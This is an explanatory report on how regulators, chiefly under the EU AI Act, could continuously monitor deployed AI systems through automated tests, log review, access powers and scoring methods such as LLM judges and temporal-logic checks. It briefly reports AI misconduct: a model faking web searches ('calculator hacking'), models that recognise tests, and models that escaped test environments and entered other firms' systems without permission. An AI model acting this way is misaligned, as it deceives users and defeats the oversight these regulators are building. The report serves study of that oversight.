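# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems by regulators through automated evaluation

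## What continuous monitoring means and why regulators want it

Continuous monitoring of an AI system means measuring it repeatedly while people are using it, on a schedule or whenever it changes. An audit, by contrast, gives one result on one date. In automated monitoring, software sends questions to the system or reads records of past conversations, scores the answers, and raises an alert when a score crosses a set limit. Regulators are interested because far more AI systems now reach the public than inspectors could examine by hand, and because a system can change the day after an inspector approves it.

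### The terms, with an example

A bank might offer its customers an assistant that answers questions about credit, such as whether to merge two loans or how a missed payment would affect a mortgage application. The bank buys access to the language model behind the assistant from an AI company, then adds its own written instructions, its product documents, a connection to account data and a filter that blocks certain replies. The AI company is the provider, the firm that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The deployed system is the combination of model, instructions, tools and filter that the customer deals with.

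Two banks can buy the same model and end up with assistants that give different advice, so a test of the model alone shows little about either assistant. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that the model is commonly a small part of the working software and much of the risk comes from the data, settings and connecting code around it. The EU's AI Act also uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", but its definitions (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) allow one firm to be both. A bank that puts the assistant into service under its own name can count as a provider of that system. In the example here, "provider" always means the AI company.

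*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines an audit as the measurement of a system's output against a normative standard by someone other than the system's maker. An auditor of the bank might spend a week in March asking the assistant questions in the name of invented customers who are identical except for sex or origin, and report in April whether the advice differed. Each question is an active test, a prompt or task sent in order to score the response. In a log review, software scores records of real conversations. With active tests, a regulator can choose the question, repeat it a hundred times and put it to every bank in the country. Logs show what customers actually asked, including things no tester thought of, but they are full of personal financial details and are stored on the firms' own servers.

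Drift is a change in a system's behaviour over time, whether or not its name or version changes. The bank's software calls the model by a name the provider assigned, and Facchini distinguishes two kinds of drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider has changed how it delivers the model, for instance the safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the provider has replaced or withdrawn the model.

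### Why testing before release is not enough

Firms test their systems before release, and the tests are useful, but a pass in March implies little about the answers customers get in September, or even about the next answer in March.

Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, which should in principle disappear at zero. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) repeated identical financial tasks sixteen times per condition. At temperature zero, small models of seven or eight billion parameters were consistent in every run, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5 per cent. At a slightly higher temperature, one of the small models stayed fully consistent on database queries and summaries but fell to about 56 per cent on questions it had to answer from retrieved documents, which is much of what the bank's assistant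 would do. Some of this variation may be harmless, since two differently worded answers can give the same advice.

Decisions can vary as well, which matters more to a customer. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took consumer finance complaints from a public US database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy the complainant should get. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites did change facts; two other models that checked a sample flagged material changes in 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of it. Decisions still varied among rewrites that neither model had flagged. Yet the rates at which age, education and income groups received money differed by no more than half a percentage point. An auditor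 who compared group averages would have found little wrong, and one who submitted each complaint only once would have missed the variation.

Real use also differs from laboratory testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" with several causes: many benchmarks measure something other than the ability they are named after, benchmark scores predict real behaviour poorly, and testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. OpenAI could measure how poorly tests predict behaviour because it holds both the test results and the usage logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series with what the released models did in ChatGPT. Some forecasts came from a common kind of safety test that uses prompts known to have provoked misbehaviour in the past. For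 types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time.

That result supports better testing before release, but the better test depended on logs from systems already in use, and some of its forecasts were badly wrong. OpenAI's researchers had identified a behaviour they named calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the released model produced 35.2. The main ChatGPT study also excluded traffic from business accounts and from outside software that calls the models directly, as the bank's assistant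 would.

Even an accurate forecast would become outdated, because the provider can change the model at any time. Facchini points out that the bank then has to monitor the model, though it neither makes the change nor sees when it happens. Of four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later, and its behaviour had shifted. Customers' questions also change, which Williams and colleagues link to seasons, world events and new applications. For the median type of misbehaviour they tracked, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although OpenAI was also revising the models' instructions in those months, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Even the same customer can give inconsistent information. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) builds on the finding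 that people who are asked twice about their appetite for financial risk often give different answers, for reasons such as mood that have nothing to do with their finances, and tests how much this changes the recommendations of seven models.

Ordinary software monitoring would miss most of this. Naveed and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for cases in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality, fairness or safety declines. The bank's dashboard would show that the assistant was answering promptly, but not that its advice had become worse.

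Testing before release is still necessary, since monitoring detects a fault only after customers have encountered it. Both can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues note this limit for their own simulations, and it applies equally to a regulator who samples logs.

Regulators in other fields have long monitored products after sale. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) made an early case for doing the same with AI, citing the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks the effects of medicines on the whole population. The evidence it cites is mixed. Incident reporting in healthcare works best where standard corrective actions follow, and accident investigation in transport has sharply cut deaths only in high-income countries. Collecting data seems to achieve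 little unless someone acts on it.

### What practitioners lack

The fullest official account of the field comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, is based on a literature review and three online workshops. The team started with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories, and the review grew to 87 papers. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, were attended by 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, respectively. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes. The report records what practitioners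 think and what they find lacking. The team did not test any monitoring tools, and the number of comments on a problem does not show how often it occurs.

Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring. The last column applies each to the bank.

| Category | Question | Example from the bank's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are its repayment figures still correct after a model update? |
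| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often does it time out or fail to load account data? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Do customers understand the advice and its limits? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can a cleverly worded message extract another customer's balance? |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and directives? | Do applicants who differ only in sex get the same advice? |
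| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do households that use it end up deeper in debt? |

Compliance is the category closest to a regulator's work, and it was among the categories with the fewest comments and excerpts. These were mostly about what to monitor, and much less about how to monitor it.

The main finding is a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools. Attendees did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. They were unsure what to measure, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and how to respond to an anomaly. They often had no reliable correct answers to score against. They could not agree on how often to measure, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Probably the most difficult complaint for a regulator who hopes to monitor many systems at once is that each use needs its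 own metrics, which makes a common monitoring platform hard to build. For example, a test suite for the bank's assistant would be of little use for one that drafts medical notes.

The shortage of standards has already had legal consequences. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than lawmakers expected. Duties for a large group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

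### Who does the measuring

People use "monitoring" for three activities with different parties in charge, and they can easily take an argument for one as an argument for another.

Most monitoring today consists of firms watching their own systems. The AI Act's "post-market monitoring system" is of this kind. The European Commission page defines it as activities of providers, who collect experience from the use of their products to spot any need for correction. In a large-scale example, OpenAI's study used a model to grade responses from about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, real and replayed, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It is hard to tell how well such monitoring works in general. Of the 78 sources in which Naveed and colleagues found an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation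 in live production. For generative AI, the evidence came mainly from vendors and other non-academic sources.

A regulator can supervise that work by reading the bank's documentation, asking for periodic reports, and checking that the bank has set alert limits and named someone to respond. But the evidence still comes from the bank. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, criticises the AI Act for relying largely on what firms report before a product reaches the market, and says the periodic reports that follow may not enable regulators to monitor agents effectively. At the NIST workshops, one attendee asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

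The regulator can instead measure the systems itself. It writes or commissions tests, sends them to the bank's assistant and those of its competitors, scores all the answers on one scale, and repeats the exercise every week or whenever a provider changes a model. Where it has access to logs, it scores them with its own software. This report is about such direct measurement, which is still rare. In 2024, Stein and Dunlop found that the relevant information was scattered among cloud hosts, application makers and users, and that governments mostly lacked the power to demand it. Legal access is still a problem. Even where outsiders do test systems, an attendee told Rao and colleagues, the tests tend to be single events. *Same Person, Different Advice* offers some reusable material, with its code and all 77,014 model replies released so that a deployer or a regulator could run the same audit on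 any AI adviser.

Whether direct measurement could become routine depends on three questions. The first is whether regulators can measure hundreds of systems that each need somewhat different tests. The second is whether they can trust the results, since a model's answers vary from run to run, software does the scoring, and some models can distinguish a test from real use. The third is who could run the tests credibly, since firms have a stake in the results and many public agencies have too few people who understand the technology.

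## Getting access to the systems and the legal power to test them

Before a regulator can test the credit assistants in a country's banks, it has to know which banks have one, which model each assistant uses, and when the assistant or its model has changed. It then needs access to the assistants, and it usually needs a legal power to demand any access beyond what a customer has. The EU has set out such powers in detail and began to use them in August 2026.

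### Finding out which systems are in use

The AI Act requires providers to register in an EU database any AI system meant for certain high-risk uses, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. A tool that scores loan applicants must be registered, but an assistant that only explains how loans work may not need to be. Public bodies that use a high-risk system must register too. Private deployers need not, so the database could show a supervisor that a lending tool exists without showing which banks have bought it.

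A provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk, even though it is meant for a listed use. The provider must still register the system, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that also postponed the high-risk duties, shortened the form. To cut costs, lawmakers removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The list was probably the more useful of the two to a national supervisor who wants to know which systems are in use in their country.

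The database will fill slowly. The definition of a high-risk system starts to apply to the listed uses on 2 December 2027, and systems already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Since providers revise AI software often, how many systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

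The Commission has better information about the underlying models. Providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Firms that build products on someone else's model can report suspected breaches through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These complaints alert the Commission to problems but do not provide a list of the products that contain a given model.

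AI agents are even harder to count. A firm may start thousands of copies in the morning and stop them by evening, and a product register does not list each copy. Researchers have proposed agent identifiers, machine-readable labels that an agent would attach to its requests so that a website or bank could tell which system was acting and which firm was responsible for it. A regulator could then count agents from the records of the websites and banks they contact, without asking their makers. This count would miss unlabelled agents, which would probably include stolen agents and any that had broken out of a test.

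### What each level of access allows

The table starts with what any customer of the bank can see and ends with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour.

| Access | What the regulator can measure | Cost in privacy and trade secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface, with the regulator posing as a customer | Advice as customers get it, with the bank's instructions and filter in place; differences between banks | Almost none if the customers are invented |
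| Dedicated interface for the regulator's software | The same question repeated thousands of times; two model versions side by side; replies with and without the filter | Low for customers; the firm may reveal settings and unreleased versions |
| Usage logs | What real customers asked, how often the advice was wrong, faults no tester thought of | High: customers' debts, health and family affairs |
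| Internal tools and documents | The firm's own test results, alerts and history of changes | Mainly trade secrets, plus personal data where the tools display conversations |
| Weights and hosting infrastructure | Activity inside the model; behaviour after retraining or without safeguards | Little customer data, but a leak of the weights would be irreversible |

A bank supervisor can learn a lot through the public interface, although testing an assistant behind a login would require accounts for fictitious customers. The supervisor cannot tell from outside why an answer changed. If the advice gets worse, the provider may have altered the model or the bank may have edited its instructions. A dedicated interface lets the supervisor hold the instructions fixed and swap the model. However, the firm then knows which questions come from the supervisor and could handle them differently, which is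 one reason to keep some tests hidden.

Logs are the hardest level of access to settle. OpenAI's better forecasts depended on real conversations, but removing the name from a conversation about someone's debts, divorce and small town does not make it anonymous. A supervisor can limit the privacy risk by running its scoring software on the bank's servers and taking only the totals, but then it has to trust the bank to supply complete logs.

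Checks for discrimination require even more sensitive data, such as customers' ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus widens the right of providers and deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This provision applies to firms, so a supervisor may find it simpler to have the bank run the comparison or to test the system with invented customers.

A regulator that reads a provider's internal results still depends on the choices the provider made in producing them. The opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published account of its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as able but unwilling. The choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but another firm could count refusals as failures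 and report a much lower score for a similar model. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that providers have to record what they decided at each. Software that compares many firms would need something like this to put their figures on one scale.

Weights are most useful for testing what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. They would add little to a test of the bank's assistant, because they don't contain the bank's instructions, documents or filter.

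### Monitoring by the provider under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act, the part that sounds most like continuous monitoring, leaves the work to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, partly from deployers, to check its "continuous compliance". They must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation. Banks can include this monitoring in the internal controls that financial law already requires. A supervisor could read the plan and judge whether it is adequate, but Article 72 does not oblige anyone to send the supervisor regular results.

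Article 72's monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postpones only three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of legislation, treats the duty as in force from that day for AI in regulated products. But the postponed sections contain both the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that providers are supposed to check, so until they apply, no rule in force classes the systems to be monitored as high-risk. The duty will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

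### Testing a model under Articles 91 to 93

The Commission's direct testing powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. The bank's assistant runs on one. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text.

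The mildest formal step is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask providers for the documents they must keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Such an investigation typically follows a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the board of member state representatives, and a request for access must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline.

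If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests, or that refuses access for an evaluation, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). If the Commission could not fine providers for refusing access, a provider could block the test and leave it with no evidence for any other penalty.

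Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code but is vague about how deep the access can go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. Under its Article 2, the Commission can demand internal access, access to the weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, as long as that access is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes, without which a provider could grant access but limit it to ten questions an hour, too few for automated testing.

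The list does not include users' conversations. Employee-level access might include them, because some employees can read logs. But the regulation has no specific rule on how the Commission should handle such material, so reviewing logs would raise questions of data protection law that the regulation does not answer.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider could collect the questions and train the next version to answer them. Even with logging off, the provider still knows that an evaluation is under way, and if the test runs on the provider's servers, the Commission needs some way to confirm that the logging has stopped. Providers can reasonably object that access records are a basic security measure.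 If someone copied the weights while logging was off, the provider might have no record of who did it. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room to keep security records that do not reveal the questions, though the regulation does not explicitly provide for this.

### From a test result to an order

Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows the European Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. If an automated test showed a model giving much more dangerous answers after an update, the result could supply part of that evidence. But a score that crosses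 a limit is not in itself a breach of the law, so someone would have to connect the score to a duty in the Act.

The ordinary route is slower. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider could release a new version of the model in that time, and the case would then concern a version that customers no longer use. Article 6 partly addresses this by letting the Commission reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, if the provider breaks its commitments, or if the decision rested on false or incomplete information.

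Once the provider has the preliminary findings, Article 8 also entitles it to the documents they mention, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts it has named to the Commission can normally read the file without redactions, but they may not pass the contents on and may use them only for the case. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents. These are normal rights of defence, but they make it harder for a regulator to put the same secret questions to a model every month. If the findings rely on particular questions, the provider has a strong claim to see those questions, and the regulator may then have to replace them. The regulation does not specify whether a bank of unused test questions counts as an internal document.

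### The first enforcement steps

For the first year the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission still describes them as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special obligations. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, found supervision up to then "very cooperative". The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

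During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, in the companies' own tests of hacking ability, models had left the test environment, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

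It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If the models that escaped were unreleased, the companies can argue that Articles 91 to 93 did not yet apply to them. The Commission can reply that the Act requires providers to notify it of the most advanced models while still developing them, so some duties must begin before release. The companies' argument would also be weaker for any model already on sale when the company tested it.

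The Commission would still be able to monitor deployed systems after a defeat, since those systems are on the market by definition. But a provider may use its most capable model internally for months before any customer sees it, and the Commission could lose the ability to monitor the model during that time.

### Standing monitoring or one case at a time

Articles 91 to 93 read like powers for individual cases. Each evaluation concerns a particular model and requires a consultation, a reasoned request with a deadline, and one of the two grounds. The Commission could not easily use these powers to connect its software to every provider and leave it running.

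Article 92 does not limit how long an evaluation may last, and the European Commission can investigate systemic risk without suspecting a breach. Article 14 of the implementing regulation covers information that providers share in "real or near real-time" through software interfaces, with the Commission deciding the method and the duration. This is the closest the rules come to continuous monitoring, but Article 14 governs only how information is shared. It does not create a new right to demand information, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the powers in the Act. The rules seem to support a long evaluation of one named model, with live data for a fixed period. A permanent connection to all models would be much harder to defend in court.

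Providers could also agree to more than the law requires. If a provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make that promise binding, and regular test access could perhaps be one such promise. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would give the Commission a lasting presence there instead of having to make repeated requests.

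None of these provisions lets the Commission test the bank's assistant, which is a system built on a model. For deployed systems, the Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive powers mainly where one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, and where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot sold by the maker of its model therefore generally falls to the AI Office, while the bank's assistant stays with national authorities because the bank bought its model from another company. Tracing a fault from the assistant back to the model means moving from one authority's jurisdiction to another's.

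Within its jurisdiction, the AI Office has somewhat more scope to supervise systems routinely than models. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union allowed it to order access to a system, make a firm retain data, inspect premises and appoint outside experts to help it monitor compliance. It can use its general powers before it opens an investigation. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach involving one of these systems has to ask the AI Office to look into it, and may wait up to four months to learn whether the office will act.

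As written, these powers go well beyond what the Commission has reportedly done with them. So far it is known to have held dialogues and sent written questions, and there is no public sign yet of an evaluation that used employee-level access or live data.

The United States has no federal statute equivalent to Article 92. NIST, the standards agency, cannot force a company to hand over a model, so its testing depends on agreements with the companies. The Federal Trade Commission can compel firms to produce documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive practices, and bank examiners can inspect the records and software of the banks they supervise. An American bank examiner may therefore have more access to the bank's assistant than to the model inside it. The European Commission can demand the model's weights but has no direct authority over the assistant.

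## Building the automated tests

Suppose a national bank supervisor has gained access to 400 credit-advice assistants like the one in the example. It chooses ten properties to measure, such as whether repayment figures are correct and whether men and women get the same advice, and writes 200 test items for each. Every week its software puts all 2,000 items to every assistant, making 800,000 calls a week. Before the first call, the supervisor has to turn legal duties into things software can count, write the items, choose how to score the replies, decide which scores should raise an alert, and plan what evidence to keep.

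### From a legal duty to a measurable property

Software can indirectly check, for example, the duty not to treat customers worse because of their sex. It compares the advice given to pairs of invented customers who differ only in sex, as in the earlier audit example. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls this perturbation testing. The score is the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes.

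The supervisor still has to define what counts as a change, which could be a different loan amount, different advice on whether to apply, or an extra warning. IMDA points out that a recommendation can stay the same while the explanation becomes stereotyped, which a simple count of changed recommendations would miss. Customers also reveal their sex indirectly, for example by mentioning a pregnancy, so the guidance suggests varying such cues and combining them.

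Language models answer partly at random, so some pairs will differ for reasons unrelated to sex. The supervisor therefore needs a control, in which it sends the same question twice. If the advice changes in 6 per cent of the male-female pairs and 5 per cent of the identical pairs, the test has found little evidence of discrimination, although the 6 per cent alone might have looked like a serious problem.

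The other common approach, parity testing, compares error rates between whole groups. It needs enough cases with known correct answers from each group. The tester must also choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. One definition requires a lending tool to be equally likely to approve creditworthy men and creditworthy women, while another requires its approvals to be equally reliable for both. IMDA cites a theorem that no system can satisfy every such definition at once. Where the law does not name a measure, choosing one is partly a legal decision, and banks that score badly will probably contest it.

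Existing law sometimes supplies the threshold for a test. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company that sells software for scoring job candidates, worked with the testing firm Asenion to check its product for bias. They created candidates who gave identical answers but differed in gender and race, then applied the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's success rate is a sign of possible bias if it is below 80 per cent of the reference group's.

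COMPL-AI, a free test suite from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tries to turn the EU AI Act as a whole into tests. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* describes how it tests for the robustness the Act requires, by checking whether small changes of wording alter a model's answers and whether the model resists attacks. The scores are relative and the developers propose no threshold for compliance, so COMPL-AI can show that one model is more robust than another, but not that either is robust enough for the law. INSAIT acknowledges that copyright and user privacy remain difficult to benchmark. Many of the questions come from general knowledge tests, so a bank supervisor would learn little about credit advice from them.

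Some duties concern paperwork, such as keeping a monitoring plan. Questioning an assistant can't test these, but a language model can read the documents. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that compares a description of an AI system with five major policies, including the AI Act, in under two minutes and for about 3 dollars. Checking the documents for all 400 assistants would therefore cost about 1,200 dollars. Between 87 and 94 per cent of the tool's scores fell within one point of the experts' labels. A regulator could first try such a tool on *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a set of 120 fictional system documents that legal experts have labelled for compliance with the Act. A bank with excellent documents can still have a poor assistant, so checking documents cannot replace testing the assistant.

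### Writing and running the items

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so the supervisor's 200 is at the upper end. For the comparison of men and women, 200 items make only 100 pairs. An assistant that passes all 200 items on some property could still fail about 1.5 per cent of the time, because a system with that failure rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

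Credit specialists would write the first test items, since they know which mistakes harm customers. A language model can then produce variations in the style of different customers, with the spelling mistakes and missing details of real messages, and the specialists would check a sample. IMDA warns that multiple-choice questions give no meaningful result for a chatbot that people talk to freely, which rules out many public benchmarks.

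Running the items takes a lot of software work, most of it ordinary. The 400 assistants have different logins and message formats, so the supervisor needs a connector for each. Every item should start a new conversation, or an earlier answer could influence a later one. An assistant that can open a loan application needs a test account, so the weekly round doesn't leave thousands of false applications in the bank's records.

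The load on each bank is small. Two thousand questions a week is about 12 an hour.

### Four ways of scoring the replies

| Method | How it works | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed answers | Software compares the reply with a stored correct answer | Wrong repayment figures; a planted account number that appears in a reply | Correct answers in unexpected words; poor advice where no single answer is right |
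| Formal rules over sequences of events | Software labels each step of a conversation and checks the order against a logical rule | A loan recommendation before a required question | Bad advice given in the correct order; events that nobody thought to label |
| Automated judge | A model grades the reply against written criteria | Misleading, incomplete or stereotyped explanations | Faults the judge itself does not recognise; patterns spread over a long conversation |
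| Probing agent | A model converses with the assistant over many turns and adapts to its replies | Safeguards that fail under persistence; faults that no fixed item covers | Small differences between banks, since each assistant gets a different conversation |

Comparing replies with fixed answers is the cheapest method, and it always gives the same reply the same score. It works for a repayment calculation but not for a paragraph about whether to merge two loans. For longer replies, IMDA recommends breaking the text into separate claims and comparing each with a list of expected claims. If four of a reply's five claims match a list of eight, the reply is 80 per cent precise and 50 per cent complete. A credit supervisor would care about both measures, because an assistant can mislead a customer by leaving out the early repayment fee, even if everything it says is true.

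An automated judge can assess replies to questions that have no standard answer, and it can assess more of them than any human team could. Automated judges can be inconsistent or favour longer answers, so people need to check some of their decisions.

Probing agents come from security testing. When the French firm Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's customer chatbot in Singapore, its software wrote attack prompts in six categories, such as hate and illegal activity, scored each reply with a model, and used the score to improve the next attempt. A bank supervisor could have a similar agent send twenty messages to a bank's assistant to try to get it to promise to approve a loan. A successful attempt proves that the weakness exists, but the success rate depends heavily on how good the agent is, so a better agent could raise the rate at every bank even if no bank had changed its assistant.

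### TRAC and rules about the order of events

Many of a credit adviser's duties require steps to happen in a certain order, such as obtaining consent before running a credit check. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) introduces a family of algorithms for such rules called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). A labeller, usually a language model, records which relevant events have happened at each step. Conventional software then checks whether the order of events breaks the rule.

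The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation that engineers have long used to verify software and hardware. Take the rule that an assistant must not recommend a loan until it has asked about existing debts. In this notation it becomes:

□¬recommend ∨ (¬recommend U ask)

The symbol □ stands for "always", ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and U for "until". In words, either the assistant never recommends a loan, or it does not recommend one until it has asked about debts.

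After each exchange, the software rewrites the formula to describe what must still hold in the rest of the conversation, a technique called progression. Suppose a customer wants to borrow for a car and the assistant first asks about income. The assistant has neither recommended a loan nor asked about debts, so the formula stays the same and the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet". If the assistant then recommends a five-year loan, the first half of the formula becomes false because there has been a recommendation. The second half also becomes false because no question about debts came first, so the verdict is "violated". If the assistant had asked about debts instead, the second half would have become true and the verdict would be "satisfied", whatever it recommended later.

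TRAC also saves the steps at which the formula changed, so the supervisor can show the bank which reply broke the rule. This is harder with a judge's overall grade. One variant resets the rule after each verdict so the software can count repeated breaches.

TRAC can never flag a violation of a rule that only requires something to happen "eventually". For example, if an assistant must eventually give debt-advice contacts to a customer who reports trouble paying, it could always do so in the next message. The supervisor would have to add a deadline, such as the next three replies.

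To test the method, Alamdari and colleagues had AI agents carry out tasks in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game, and using a thermometer in a virtual science lab. The agents had to follow rules, such as delivering one package before another. Over 40 runs, TRAC with a language model as labeller detected breaches more accurately than language models that judged the logs without TRAC. Even with small labelling models, TRAC did better than the largest judge models. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about the order of events, not just recognising them.

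A further experiment used artificial sequences in which one event had to follow another. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled simple rules well at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but they were less accurate when the rules were complex.

These results are good evidence for separating the labelling from the logic, though the comparison favours TRAC somewhat. The researchers defined the correct answer as TRAC's own output given perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower its accuracy. They did not test whether a formula captures the meaning of a legal duty, and they translated the rules by hand in two of the three settings. Labelling accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent in the science lab but only 77 to 79 per cent in the truck setting. Credit conversations could be even harder to label. For example, it is debatable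 whether an assistant that asks "What are your monthly outgoings?" has asked about debts. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest, so current judges may do better.

Another version of TRAC predicts violations and tries to prevent them. It generates several possible continuations, estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps, and intervenes if the risk is too high, for example by adding a reminder of the rule to the prompt. For every combination of model and setting, at least one type of intervention reduced violations. This version is more useful to a bank, which controls its assistant, than to a supervisor who only observes it.

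### Setting limits and keeping evidence

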